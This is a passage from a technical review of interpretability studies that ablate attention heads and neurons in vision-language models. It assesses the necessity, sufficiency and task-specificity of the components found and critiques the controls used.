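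The two scoring methods for task neurons tend to exclude neurons whose activation is constant. The attribution patching score is proportional to the difference in a neuron's activation between two inputs, which is zero if the activation is constant. HONES measures a drop after a head is replaced, which is also zero if the neuron's activation stays the same. Ranking by activation size, as Lu and colleagues did for LLaVA, puts neurons with large constant activations near the top.

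Wang, Hu and Jiang also ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size and masked about 3,500 of them. Accuracy on questions fell by only 6.8%, even though the masked neurons should probably have included the five that collapse the model. One possible explanation is that HONES defines neurons by their activations at the last token, and masking them only there would leave a large activation at the start of the prompt intact.

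HONES also provides some evidence about neurons that serve several tasks. Wang, Hu and Jiang took the top 1% of neurons for each of the four tasks and grouped them by which lists they appeared on. Most were on only one list. For each task, the table shows the relative drop in LLaVA's performance after masking three of these groups.

| Task | Neurons on this task's list only | Most damaging shared group | Neurons on all four lists |
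|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5.9% | 10.7% (with retrieval) | 1.4% |
| Reading text | 6.5% | 9.8% (with questions) | 0.2% |
| Captions | 6.2% | 14.3% (with questions and reading) | 3.9% |
| Retrieval | 2.7% | 6.3% (with questions) | 1.2% |

The neurons on only one list seem fairly specific to that list's task. Masking those for questions lowered performance on the other tasks by at most 1.5%, and masking those for captions slightly improved reading and retrieval. Masking the neurons shared by all four lists did little damage, so they did not cause the collapse.

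A neuron on the lists for two tasks can matter more for one than the other. Masking the group shared by questions and reading lowered reading performance by 9.8% but accuracy on questions by only 1.3%. The effect of masking a group also depends on the pictures. Many of the photographs contained written words. When Wang, Hu and Jiang covered the words, the damage to captions from masking the group shared by captions, questions and reading fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the damage from masking the group shared only by captions and questions rose from 5.0% to 11.0%.

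## How many attention heads a behaviour depends on

To find out how many heads a behaviour depends on, researchers ablate the top-ranked head, then the top two, then the top three, and plot the remaining performance against the number of heads ablated. They can also keep only the top heads and ablate all the others. Stöhr and colleagues did both with the same rankings in three generative VLMs. They found that about 1% of the decoder's heads were necessary, but no set they tried was sufficient until it contained most of the decoder's heads.

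### A few necessary heads

The test images are the pairs from the patching experiments, in which two objects swap places. They are flat coloured shapes, rendered 3D scenes or photographs. Dividing them by type and by direction (left or right, above or below, in front or behind) gives 12 datasets. For each direction, Stöhr and colleagues ranked the heads by their recovery scores from patching. They then mean-ablated the top-ranked heads at every token position, adding one head at a time up to 32 and in larger steps after that.

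They report the smallest number of heads whose ablation brings the necessity score below 0.1, meaning that less than a tenth of the logit difference remains. The score must also stay below 0.1 for every larger set they tried. As a control, they repeated the test with three random rankings per model. The head counts in the table are medians over the 12 datasets.

| | Gemma3-4B | Ministral3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
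|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the decoder | 272 | 832 | 1,152 |
| Average accuracy before ablation | 69% | 85% | 96.5% |
| Top-ranked heads to ablate | 1 (0.4%) | 7 (0.8%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Range over the datasets | 1 to 31 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 27 |
| Random heads to ablate | 91 (33%) | 208 (25%) | 576 (50%) |

Random ablation takes about 30 times as many heads in Ministral, 48 times as many in InternVL and 91 times as many in Gemma. Stöhr and colleagues scored and tested the heads on the same datasets, which probably makes the ranking look slightly better than it is, but overfitting could hardly produce gaps this large.

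For Gemma, four heads is a better estimate than one of how many it takes to remove the behaviour. On several datasets, ablating the top head or the top two makes the score negative, which counts as below 0.1 but means that the model now tends to give the opposite answer. A model that reliably says "left" when the answer is "right" is still using the picture. The score settles at zero only after about four heads are ablated. Stöhr and colleagues explain the reversal by other heads that normally oppose the top one and are no longer counteracted once it is ablated. Gemma is also the weakest of the three models at this task. Its two highest counts, 11 and 31, come from front-or-behind questions that it answers at chance level, and without them its range is 1 to 5.

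The count also varies with the type of image. InternVL needed 10 to 14 heads for flat shapes, but for left-or-right questions it needed 25 with 3D scenes and 27 with photographs.

### Most of the decoder for sufficiency

When Stöhr and colleagues kept only the top-ranked heads, the sufficiency score stayed at zero for most set sizes and passed 0.5 only when they kept 71 to 100% of the heads. Random rankings required 70 to 100%, so the ranking, though excellent at finding necessary heads, was hardly better than chance at finding sufficient ones.

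This is partly because the test starts with every head in the decoder ablated, so no information can move between token positions. The output at the last position, where the model produces its answer, then depends only on that position's token, which is the same in every prompt. The fully ablated model therefore gives the same output for every picture and question. Since the right answers are balanced, its average logit difference is zero.

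To raise the score from there, a set of heads has to carry information to the last position about both the picture and the question, including which object the question is about. In their patching runs, Stöhr and colleagues asked about each pair of objects in both orders, so the picture alone doesn't determine the answer. If a dog is above a table, "Is the dog above or below the table?" and "Is the table above or below the dog?" have opposite answers.

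An invented network shows how a set of heads can be necessary without being sufficient. It has 10 image heads, which carry information from the picture, and 200 text heads, which process the question in five successive steps. Any four image heads can carry the full signal. Each text step passes on a share of the signal equal to $s$, the share of text heads that are intact. With $m$ image heads intact, the score is

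$$F=s^5\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{m}{4}\right)$$

Ablating the ten image heads makes $m$ zero, so the score is 0 and the set is necessary. Keeping only those ten makes $s$ zero, so the score is again 0 and the set is not sufficient. With all ten intact, the score passes 0.5 only when at least 175 text heads are also intact, for a total of 185 of the 210 heads (88%). Ablating about 78 heads (37%) at random brings the score below 0.1. These figures resemble the measured ones, but many other formulas would fit the measurements as well.

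The random control suggests that a set of 1% of the heads was almost certain to fail the sufficiency test, though Stöhr and colleagues do not draw this inference. Keeping only Ministral's top seven heads means ablating the other 825, about four times as many as random ablation needs to remove nine tenths of the effect. The equivalent figure is about three times as many in Gemma and twice as many in InternVL. Such a small set could pass only if it worked almost independently of the rest of the decoder.

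Random ablation also removes some of the top heads, about two of Ministral's seven on average, and losing those may account for part of the damage. But the top heads stay intact in the sufficiency test, where ablating more than the lowest-ranked 29% of heads still removed at least half of the effect.

The ranking may also make the sufficient set look larger than it has to be. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, so a head that only moves words of the question has the same output in both runs. Its recovery score is zero however much the behaviour depends on it. Such heads rank below every head with a positive score, so the sufficiency test restores them late.

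Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model. That may well be true, but they tested only sets built from this ranking and random sets. A direct search for sufficient sets might find a smaller one. Some of the lost performance could also come from spoofing, since the test replaces hundreds of outputs with averages at once.

### The opposite result for image-to-text flow

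When Kim and colleagues had ten VLMs name the main object in a photograph, fewer heads were enough to preserve the behaviour than had to be ablated to break it. This is probably because they blocked only the flow of information from image tokens to text tokens, so every ablated head could still move information between words.

The invented network gives either result, depending on the ablation. Blocking only the image-to-text flow leaves all 200 text heads working, so $s$ stays at 1 and only the image heads matter. The table uses the thresholds Kim and colleagues chose.

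| What the ablation blocks | Heads to keep for sufficiency above 0.8 | Heads to ablate for necessity below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text flow only | 4 | 10 |
| Each head's whole output | 196 | 10 |

With the narrower ablation, four image heads are enough to produce the behaviour, but the experimenter has to ablate all ten to stop it because the heads can replace each other. With the broader ablation, the four image heads are still enough to carry the image information, but 192 text heads must also stay intact.

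The results of random ablation in the real models fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues ablated a random 75% of the heads in each regression run, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's output still varied enough with the choice of heads to give a useful ranking. In Stöhr and colleagues' models, randomly ablating the whole outputs of 25 to 50% of the heads left less than a tenth of the effect. Sufficiency was also easy to reach with the 64 late heads of CLIP's image encoder, in a test that left those heads' inputs intact.

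The invented network leaves out heads that pass image information from one word to another. If the answer can reach the last position only through one such head, ablating that head's whole output destroys the behaviour, but blocking its access to image tokens has no effect. This may be part of the reason so few heads were necessary in Gemma and Ministral.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation, because the two studies also used different models, tasks and rankings. Naming the main object probably depends less on the exact question than judging a direction does. Kim and colleagues also chose a separate set of heads for each image, which makes small sets easier to find. Applying their ablation to the direction questions would show how much of the difference comes from the ablation.

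### Answers from the picture and answers from memory

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the heads that matter when a picture contradicts a model's prior knowledge. They showed five models 467 pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour this strawberry is and what colour a strawberry usually is. The models often answered the second question from the picture too, giving the usual colour only 18 to 56% of the time. The researchers searched for heads using only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

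Lietzow and colleagues scored each head by running the model on two questions about the same picture and patching the head's output at the last token from each run into the other. They combined the two recovery scores into one number per head and selected the heads more than two standard deviations from the centre. Promoting heads, at the positive end, push the model towards the answer from the run that supplied the patched output, and suppressing heads push it away from that answer.

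The selected heads make up 2.5 to 4.8% of each model's attention heads. That percentage is weak evidence of sparsity, because it depends mostly on the cut-off. In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, regardless of how important the heads are.

In an ablation experiment, Lietzow and colleagues set all of a model's promoting heads to zero at the last token and counted how often the answer flipped from one colour to the other.

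| Model | Promoting heads | Flipped answers from memory | Flipped answers from the picture | Memory flips from the strongest single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 18.1% |

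Without these heads, the models mostly report the colour in the picture even when the question asks for the usual one. General damage from zeroing the heads is unlikely to explain this, because answers from the picture hardly change. The promoting heads make up 1.6 to 3.8% of all heads. Ablating the suppressing heads instead flipped 0.5 to 19.2% of the answers from memory, but these groups are smaller, with 2 to 14 heads, so random groups the same size as the promoting groups would be a better control.

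Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a few heads to override it. They repeated the procedure on pictures with other oddities, such as a snowman in a desert, but had only 17 to 33 usable examples per model. Ablation flipped 38 to 59% of the answers based on memory and 4 to 14% of those based on the picture.

The asymmetry depends partly on how they chose the heads. Patching between two questions favours heads that respond to the word "usually". When they kept the question fixed and patched between the original and recoloured pictures, they got a different but overlapping set. Ablating the promoting heads in this set flipped up to 40.6% of the answers from the picture, and in three of the five models it flipped more of these than of the answers from memory. So some heads also matter for reading the colour off the picture, although no group of them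 affected those answers as much as the heads in the table affected answers from memory.

#### One head or many

The models differ in how much effect a single head has. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the examples that flipped when the whole group was ablated did not flip when any single head was ablated alone. In PaliGemma 2 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head, the eighth in layer 15, accounted for most of the group's effect.

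Ablating a group of heads can flip an answer that stays the same when any one of them is ablated. Lietzow and colleagues call this redundancy, but it could also happen if the heads' separate effects simply add up. Suppose the usual colour leads by 4 logits and eight heads each add 0.6 logits to that lead. Ablating one head leaves a lead of 3.4, so the answer stays the same. Ablating all eight turns the lead into a deficit of 0.8, so the answer flips even though no head compensates for another. Lietzow and colleagues found that ablating single heads lowered the usual colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits even when the answer did not flip, which fits addition at least as well as redundancy. Comparing the group's effect on the lead with the sum of the single-head effects would help distinguish the two explanations.

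They also describe the heads as sufficient for answers from memory, but their patching results don't support this. Copying a promoting head's output from the "usually" run into the other run changed the answer in at most 2.6% of cases. Copying in the opposite direction changed it far more often, which shows that disturbing one head can be enough to lose the answer from memory. As with the questions about directions, the evidence that the heads are necessary is much stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient.

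### Cumulative curves for finding things

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies visual grounding, in which a model reads a description such as "the man on the left" and writes the coordinates of a box around the right object. The paper looks for visual retrieval heads, the heads that find the region the text refers to. A head's score is its attention to image tokens inside the correct box while the model writes its answer, averaged over 200 examples.

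They ablated the top heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on a separate part of the RefCOCO dataset. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

| Accuracy with the top heads zeroed | None | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 9.7% | 7.5% | 86.1% |
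| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 90.4% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 20.4% | 91.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 89.0% | 50.7% | 12.4% | 8.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.4% | 83.6% | 64.5% | 32.1% | 88.9% |

Twenty heads are 1.7 to 2.6% of the total in these models. Ablating them also caused a large drop in each of seven other VLMs. Park, Choi and colleagues broke down the errors only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where most failures were valid boxes in the wrong place. The ablated model could still write an answer in the right format, so the heads seem to matter specifically for locating the object.

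For questions about directions, most of the accuracy loss came from the first few heads. Here, ablating the first three to five heads often lowers accuracy only slightly, and accuracy then drops sharply as more are ablated. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it falls by almost 70 points between the fifth head and the tenth. InternVL3.5-8B declines more gradually and still has 17% accuracy after 50 heads are ablated.

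A sudden collapse would make sense if the heads can replace each other. In the invented network, removing six of the ten image heads doesn't lower the score, and removing each further head lowers it by a quarter. The metric could also contribute, because a box can move some distance from the object before it counts as wrong.

The point at which accuracy collapses depends on the order in which the researcher removes the heads, so the collapse doesn't show that heads six to ten are more important than the first five. When Park, Choi and colleagues instead scored attention from the words of the prompt, ablating the top five heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B already lowered accuracy to 56.1%, and ablating ten lowered it to 10.5%. The two rankings give similar accuracy after ten heads but not after five.

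Ranking heads by attention works better here than it did for Kim and colleagues, perhaps partly because Park, Choi and colleagues counted only attention to the correct region while the model was writing its answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablating the top 20 heads left accuracy at 20.4% when they were ranked by attention from the answer tokens, compared with 51.1% when ranked by attention from the prompt tokens.

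Which heads matter probably depends more on the language model than on the VLM built on it. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B share the Llama-3 language model but have different image encoders and training. Zeroing the 20 heads found in LLaVA-NeXT lowered Magma's accuracy from 68.8% to 0%, and zeroing the 20 found in Magma lowered LLaVA-NeXT's from 85.8% to 5.8%.

These results all test whether the heads are necessary, and part of the damage could come from replacing their outputs with zeros instead of means. The random control does not rule this out, because heads that attend strongly to one region may have larger average outputs than random heads. Recomputing the curves with mean ablation would be a simple check.

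#### Heads that point and heads that write

A head can attend to the right place without passing on anything useful. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, separated these two properties in models that receive several pictures and a question about one of them. Pointer heads are those that attend most to the right picture, while writer heads are those whose outputs let a small trained network identify that picture among 1,200 candidates. In each of four models with 1,152 heads, only 35 to 47 heads ranked in the top 100 on both measures, though chance would give about nine.

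To find out which heads the models rely on, Park, Yu and colleagues used questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" They zeroed between 5 and 30 heads from the word "sofa" to the end of the prompt. The heads came from three groups: those on both the pointer and writer lists, those only on the pointer list and those only on the writer list. They used three random sets of each size as controls.

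Ablating heads that appeared on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Ablating heads only on the writer list was about as harmless as ablating random ones, even though a trained network could identify the right picture from their outputs. This is another case where the model doesn't seem to use decodable information. Ablating heads only on the pointer list had a smaller and less regular effect, except in InternVL3.5-8B, where ablating 25 or more of them did at least as much damage as ablating the heads on both lists when the prompt contained five or more pictures.

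They repeated the test on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With two pictures in the prompt, the intact model was right 76.1% of the time. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost from ablating each group than from ablating random heads.

| Heads zeroed | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 12.3 | 18.0 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Pointer list only | 1.1 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
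| Writer list only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The loss in the top row rises quickly and levels off after about 20 heads, but this doesn't show that the other heads are irrelevant. Guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model had only about 26 points to lose. Once ablating 20 heads has removed most of that, ablating another ten cannot do much more damage, however important they are. With ten pictures, the intact model's accuracy is only 63.7%, and the loss stops growing after about 15 heads. A cumulative curve can flatten because the remaining heads don't matter or because there is no performance left to lose, and readers need the baseline and the chance level to distinguish the two.

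#### Captions

The evidence for captioning is much weaker. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) suppressed the heads in PaliGemma-3B that attend most to image tokens. They used another VLM to judge whether the output was accurate.

| Judged accurate | Intact | 5 heads suppressed | 10 heads | 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 83% | 81% | 78% | 66% |
| Answers to questions | 68% | 72% | 72% | 68% |

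With only 100 to 200 samples, a single percentage has a standard error of roughly three to five points. The drop in captioning after ablating 20 heads is probably real, but the smaller changes could be noise. The model's decoder has only 18 layers, so 20 heads is a much larger share of it than in the retrieval studies. There was no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so the loss could come from ablating any 20 heads.

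Shanbhag and colleagues take the results as causal evidence that removing these heads makes the model's outputs less accurate. The captioning results give some support for this, but accuracy on the questions was the same with 20 heads suppressed as in the intact model. The heads that attend most to the image may not carry the information needed to answer the questions, or the model may be able to answer many of the questions without using much detail from the image.

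## Whether the components found are specific to one task

A head can be necessary for a task because it is necessary for almost everything the model does, like the five neurons whose removal collapses LLaVA. Bair and colleagues found such "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen language models, typically in the first or second layer. Ablating them lowered scores on many unrelated tasks, and the models often wrote repetitive or meaningless text rather than just wrong answers. One of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the prompt. A researcher who tested only arithmetic could easily mistake it for part of an arithmetic mechanism.

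### What each control rules out

Suppose a researcher has found ten heads for counting objects and ten for naming colours. The table shows how much accuracy two invented models lose when the researcher ablates each set.

| Points of accuracy lost | Counting heads ablated | Colour heads ablated | Ten random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, counting | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 1, colours | 5 | 40 | 1 |
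| Model 2, counting | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 2, colours | 40 | 5 | 1 |

The two models give identical results on counting questions, where ablating the counting heads does far more damage than ablating random heads or the colour heads. Only the colour questions show that Model 2's "counting heads" matter just as much for colours. To show that heads are specific to one task, a researcher therefore has to ablate both sets of heads on both tasks. Adding a text-only task is also useful, as it is for neurons.

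Random heads are still a useful baseline, but they should come from the same layers as the selected heads, since some layers matter more than others. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses this control for LLaVA. Inverting the outputs of 32 selected heads disrupted image classification, while inverting those of 32 random heads from the same layers had much less effect or none.

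Comparing selected heads with one random set is not enough, however. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) forced sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one part of an image and measured how strongly the answer followed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random sets with matching layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. A selected set could therefore look strong or weak depending on which random set it was compared with.

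The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set's attention to the image and measured the drop in the right answer's probability on questions about ImageNet photographs. They compared 12 ways of selecting heads. A set that causes a larger drop than all of 20 random sets has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. For the two strongest sets they drew 250 random sets, and both caused a larger drop than all 250. This gives a p-value of 1/251, or 0.048 after multiplying by 12 to correct for the comparisons.

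Ablating these two sets of heads lowered the probability by about 0.12. Ablating sets designed to cause general damage, such as whole layers or 400 random heads, lowered it by at most 0.025. Kadir and Sonntag had selected the heads with prompts such as "Find the truck", whereas the test asked what a photograph showed. The selected heads therefore seem to matter for reading the image, but probably for more than one visual task.

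Overfitting may explain part of V-SEAM's gains. Comparing the selected heads with random ones does not reveal this, because the random heads were not selected to fit the examples. Held-out data guards against overfitting, and HONES avoids the problem by using separate photographs for each stage.

Repeating the selection on new samples tests whether the ranking is stable. When Kadir and Sonntag split their data in half and selected 100 heads from each half, the two selections shared 96 to 99 heads. When they changed which tokens' attention they measured, for example from the last token to the words of the question, the selections shared a median of only 49.

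Gradient-based methods can find different circuits even when the data is only resampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample and measures how much circuits from resampled data overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that attribution patching with integrated gradients finds significantly different circuits when the sample changes. Nikankin and colleagues used this method on VLMs, so sampling noise could partly explain why their image and text circuits overlap so little. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reduces this instability by repeating the selection under many random deletions and keeping only the components that appear often enough.

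Stability does not establish specificity, though. Universal heads would rank high in every sample, and for every task.

### A test of specificity in language models

Li and Subramani ran the full comparison on text-only models. Their six tasks include addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John sentences and multiple-choice science questions. They selected each task's set on 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate task $B$'s set, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

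$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

The invented example has only two tasks, so the sum has one term. The gap for counting is 35 points in both models, but the gap for colours is 35 points in Model 1 and −35 in Model 2. The gap for a single task can therefore be misleading, but the average over both tasks is 35 points for Model 1 and zero for Model 2.

Li and Subramani also measured reuse, the share of one example's top-ranked units that are in the task's set. They ranked units with attribution patching with integrated gradients and, separately, with relevance patching, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the layers.

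| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The sets of heads and MLP blocks pass the random control but fail the specificity test. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own set removed, on average, 56% more of the original accuracy than ablating a random set with the same size and mix of components. But ablating another task's set reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating its own, and mean ablation gave similar results.

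The neuron sets are much more specific, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that rank highly on a typical example, so they leave most of that example's computation undescribed.

MLP blocks probably explain much of the difference. These models have only a few dozen MLP blocks, each with thousands of neurons, so any two tasks' component sets overlap heavily even though the tasks may use different neurons in the same block. With integrated gradients, MLP blocks make up more than 90% of the selected components in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks.

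This limits how far the result applies to VLMs, because most VLM studies ablate attention heads and leave the MLP blocks intact. In the Llama and Qwen models, more than half of each set consists of heads and the gap is still close to zero, but Li and Subramani ablated the MLP blocks together with the heads. If losing the shared MLP blocks destroys most of the accuracy, a task-specific effect of the heads would be hard to detect. The models also had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved images, several steps or open-ended answers.

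The neuron result is consistent with HONES, where LLaVA's neurons for a single task had little effect on the other tasks. Lietzow and colleagues' head ablations flipped most answers from memory but few from the picture, so a small set of heads in a VLM can also be fairly specific.

### Heads for eight cognitive functions

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for specialised heads in six VLMs. They had GPT-4.1 break questions about images into steps, and human annotators checked the results, leaving 5,744 smaller questions. Each has a label for one of eight functions:

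- low-level vision, such as colour and shape
- high-level vision, such as recognising objects
- recalling visual knowledge
- extracting information from text
- recalling knowledge from text
- mathematics
- inference
- choosing an answer

Jiang and colleagues trained a probe for each head and function to tell from the head's output whether the model was answering that kind of question or another kind. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads had a probe accuracy above 0.9 across the eight functions. They conclude that only a small subset of heads contributes meaningfully to the reasoning.

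The 7% figure does not measure causal necessity, for the same reasons as with the probes for spatial questions. For example, a universal head could be essential for all eight functions even if probes could not detect any of them from its output. The percentage also depends on the 0.9 threshold. Each probe also received the average output of the head's whole layer, so its accuracy depends partly on the layer.

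The ablations tested a different, larger set of heads. For each function, Jiang and colleagues took the 10% of heads with the highest probe accuracy, about 58 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and multiplied their outputs by 0.001, which is nearly the same as zero ablation. In that model, accuracy on inference questions was 1% with these heads suppressed and 85% with random heads suppressed. Accuracy on mathematics questions was 0% and 66%, respectively.

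Not all the effects were this large. Jiang and colleagues report that suppressing the identified heads differs significantly from suppressing random heads in nearly all cases, but 11 of their 48 tests have p-values above 0.05. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, suppressing the mathematics heads lowered one measure of accuracy to 72.6%, compared with 72.9% for random heads.

They also tried a form of mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over questions for a different function. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B after each intervention.

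| Function | Scaled to 0.001 | Replaced with another function's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| High-level vision | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| Visual knowledge | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Information from text | 63.0% | 35.2% |
| Knowledge from text | 57.1% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.4% | 37.2% |
| Inference | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Choosing an answer | 3.1% | 6.3% |

For mathematics, much of the damage from scaling seems to come from losing the heads' average output. For knowledge from text, replacing the heads' output with its mean did more harm than scaling, perhaps because a mean computed on object-recognition questions pushes the model towards the wrong kind of answer. The large losses on vision, inference and choosing an answer do not depend on the replacement value, but the comparison did not test mean replacement on random heads.

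#### Specific functions or general damage

The most important control is to mask one function's heads while testing another function, and Jiang and colleagues included it. Masking a function's own heads impaired it more than masking the heads for an unrelated function, which is evidence that the heads are somewhat specific.

Other results look more like general damage. After the heads for extracting information from text were suppressed, one model replied "Your answer here", copying the placeholder from its instructions. This suggests the model had stopped following the prompt, although it is only one example.

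In another experiment, suppressing the heads for any one of five basic functions lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on later mathematics questions by 50 to 83 points. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which basic functions support advanced ones. However, general damage to the model would produce the same pattern, and they did not suppress random heads as a control. They also tested only questions that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Errors could also accumulate, because later prompts included the model's own earlier answers.

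Two tests used outside benchmarks, with 200 questions each. One suppressed the high-level vision heads on OK-VQA, which combines pictures with general knowledge, and the other suppressed the mathematics heads on Clevr-Math.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3n-E2B | Gemma-3n-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, before | 54 | 55 | 46 | 51 | 21 | 20 |
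| OK-VQA, after | 7 | 55 | 44 | 53 | 18 | 21 |
| Clevr-Math, before | 94 | 70 | 20 | 93 | 14 | 14 |
| Clevr-Math, after | 0 | 59 | 29 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost much accuracy on OK-VQA. In the other five models, the high-level vision heads are clearly not universal, but they also seem unnecessary for ordinary questions about pictures. The best evidence for specificity comes from InternVL3-8B, which lost most of its accuracy on Clevr-Math when its mathematics heads were suppressed. Testing those heads on OK-VQA would have made this evidence much stronger.

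#### The follow-up on spatial reasoning

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 3,759 smaller questions about spatial reasoning. They trained one classifier on the outputs of all heads together and scored each head by its activation times the classifier's gradient. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 9% of heads scored above 0.001, and fewer than 1% did for spatial perception. These scores measure how much the classifier relies on a head, which again differs from how much the VLM relies on it, and the 0.001 threshold is arbitrary.

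Suppressing the heads for spatial perception lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on spatial perception questions to 57.7%, compared with 80.0% when random heads were suppressed. The random control is hard to interpret, however, because its accuracies on these questions match those of the untouched model to two decimal places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-2B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Either suppressing random heads had no effect on accuracy in these three models, or the paper uses the same figures for both conditions.

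On VSR, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about pictures, suppressing the spatial heads lowered accuracy from 62–66% to 18–24% in three models. A model that had lost only its spatial perception should still score about 50% by guessing, so the ablated models probably often failed to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues do not report masking across functions, which could show whether the heads matter only for spatial questions.

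### Heads for naming objects and heads for locating them

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared two tasks on the same pictures, using InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. In classification, the model identifies which objects are present, and in localisation it writes the coordinates of a box around a given object.

To score the heads, they used 50 photographs and copies from which software had removed the object. They ran the model on the copy, patched in one head's output from the original, and measured the perplexity of the correct answer, $P$. Their score, the mediation fraction, is the recovery score from activation patching with perplexity in place of the logit difference:

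$$\mathrm{MF}=\frac{P_{\text{removed}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}}-P_{\text{original}}}$$

Most heads scored close to zero on both tasks. The two tasks shared two of their ten highest-scoring heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 18 in InternVL. These top-50 overlaps are well above the roughly two heads that two random sets of 50 would share in models of this size, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues call the dominant heads largely distinct.

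Schaumlöffel and colleagues then set heads to zero cumulatively, in order of their scores, and measured localisation accuracy. Accuracy fell little when they removed heads with scores near zero, but it fell sharply when they removed either the localisation heads or the classification heads. They conclude that the model first identifies the object and then finds its boundaries.

The ablation results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the ablation damaged the model more generally. The classification heads might carry image information that the model needs for any visual task, or zeroing them might disrupt later layers. Some of the harm could come from the heads that both tasks share. The control is lenient because it uses heads that Schaumlöffel and colleagues already knew to have almost no effect in patching.

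The two explanations make different predictions for tests that they did not report.

| Heads ablated | Task | If processing is sequential | If the damage is general | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Localisation | falls | falls | falls |
| Localisation only | Classification | mostly unchanged | falls | not reported |
| Classification | Text-only questions | mostly unchanged | may fall | not reported |

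Their best evidence for a sequence comes from a different experiment, in which they blocked attention to the object's tokens in groups of layers. Both tasks depended on an early group, and localisation also depended on later processing. A sequence would produce this pattern, and the experiment does not rely on zeroing whole heads.

However, localisation may be easier to disrupt than classification. A predicted box has to match the true one closely, while a classification answer counts as correct if the object's name appears anywhere in a list. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced a random 48% of InternVL's image tokens with an average token, localisation accuracy fell from 72.6% to 59.0%, but classification accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 81.7%. Almost any mild damage could therefore harm localisation while barely affecting classification.

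## Changing behaviour through the components found

If a head carries a certain kind of information, removing or strengthening that head should change the model's behaviour predictably and leave unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged. Several groups have edited VLMs this way, usually to improve them. Their results are also evidence about whether the attributions are correct, though some edits test this much more strictly than others.

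### Removing a background cue from CLIP

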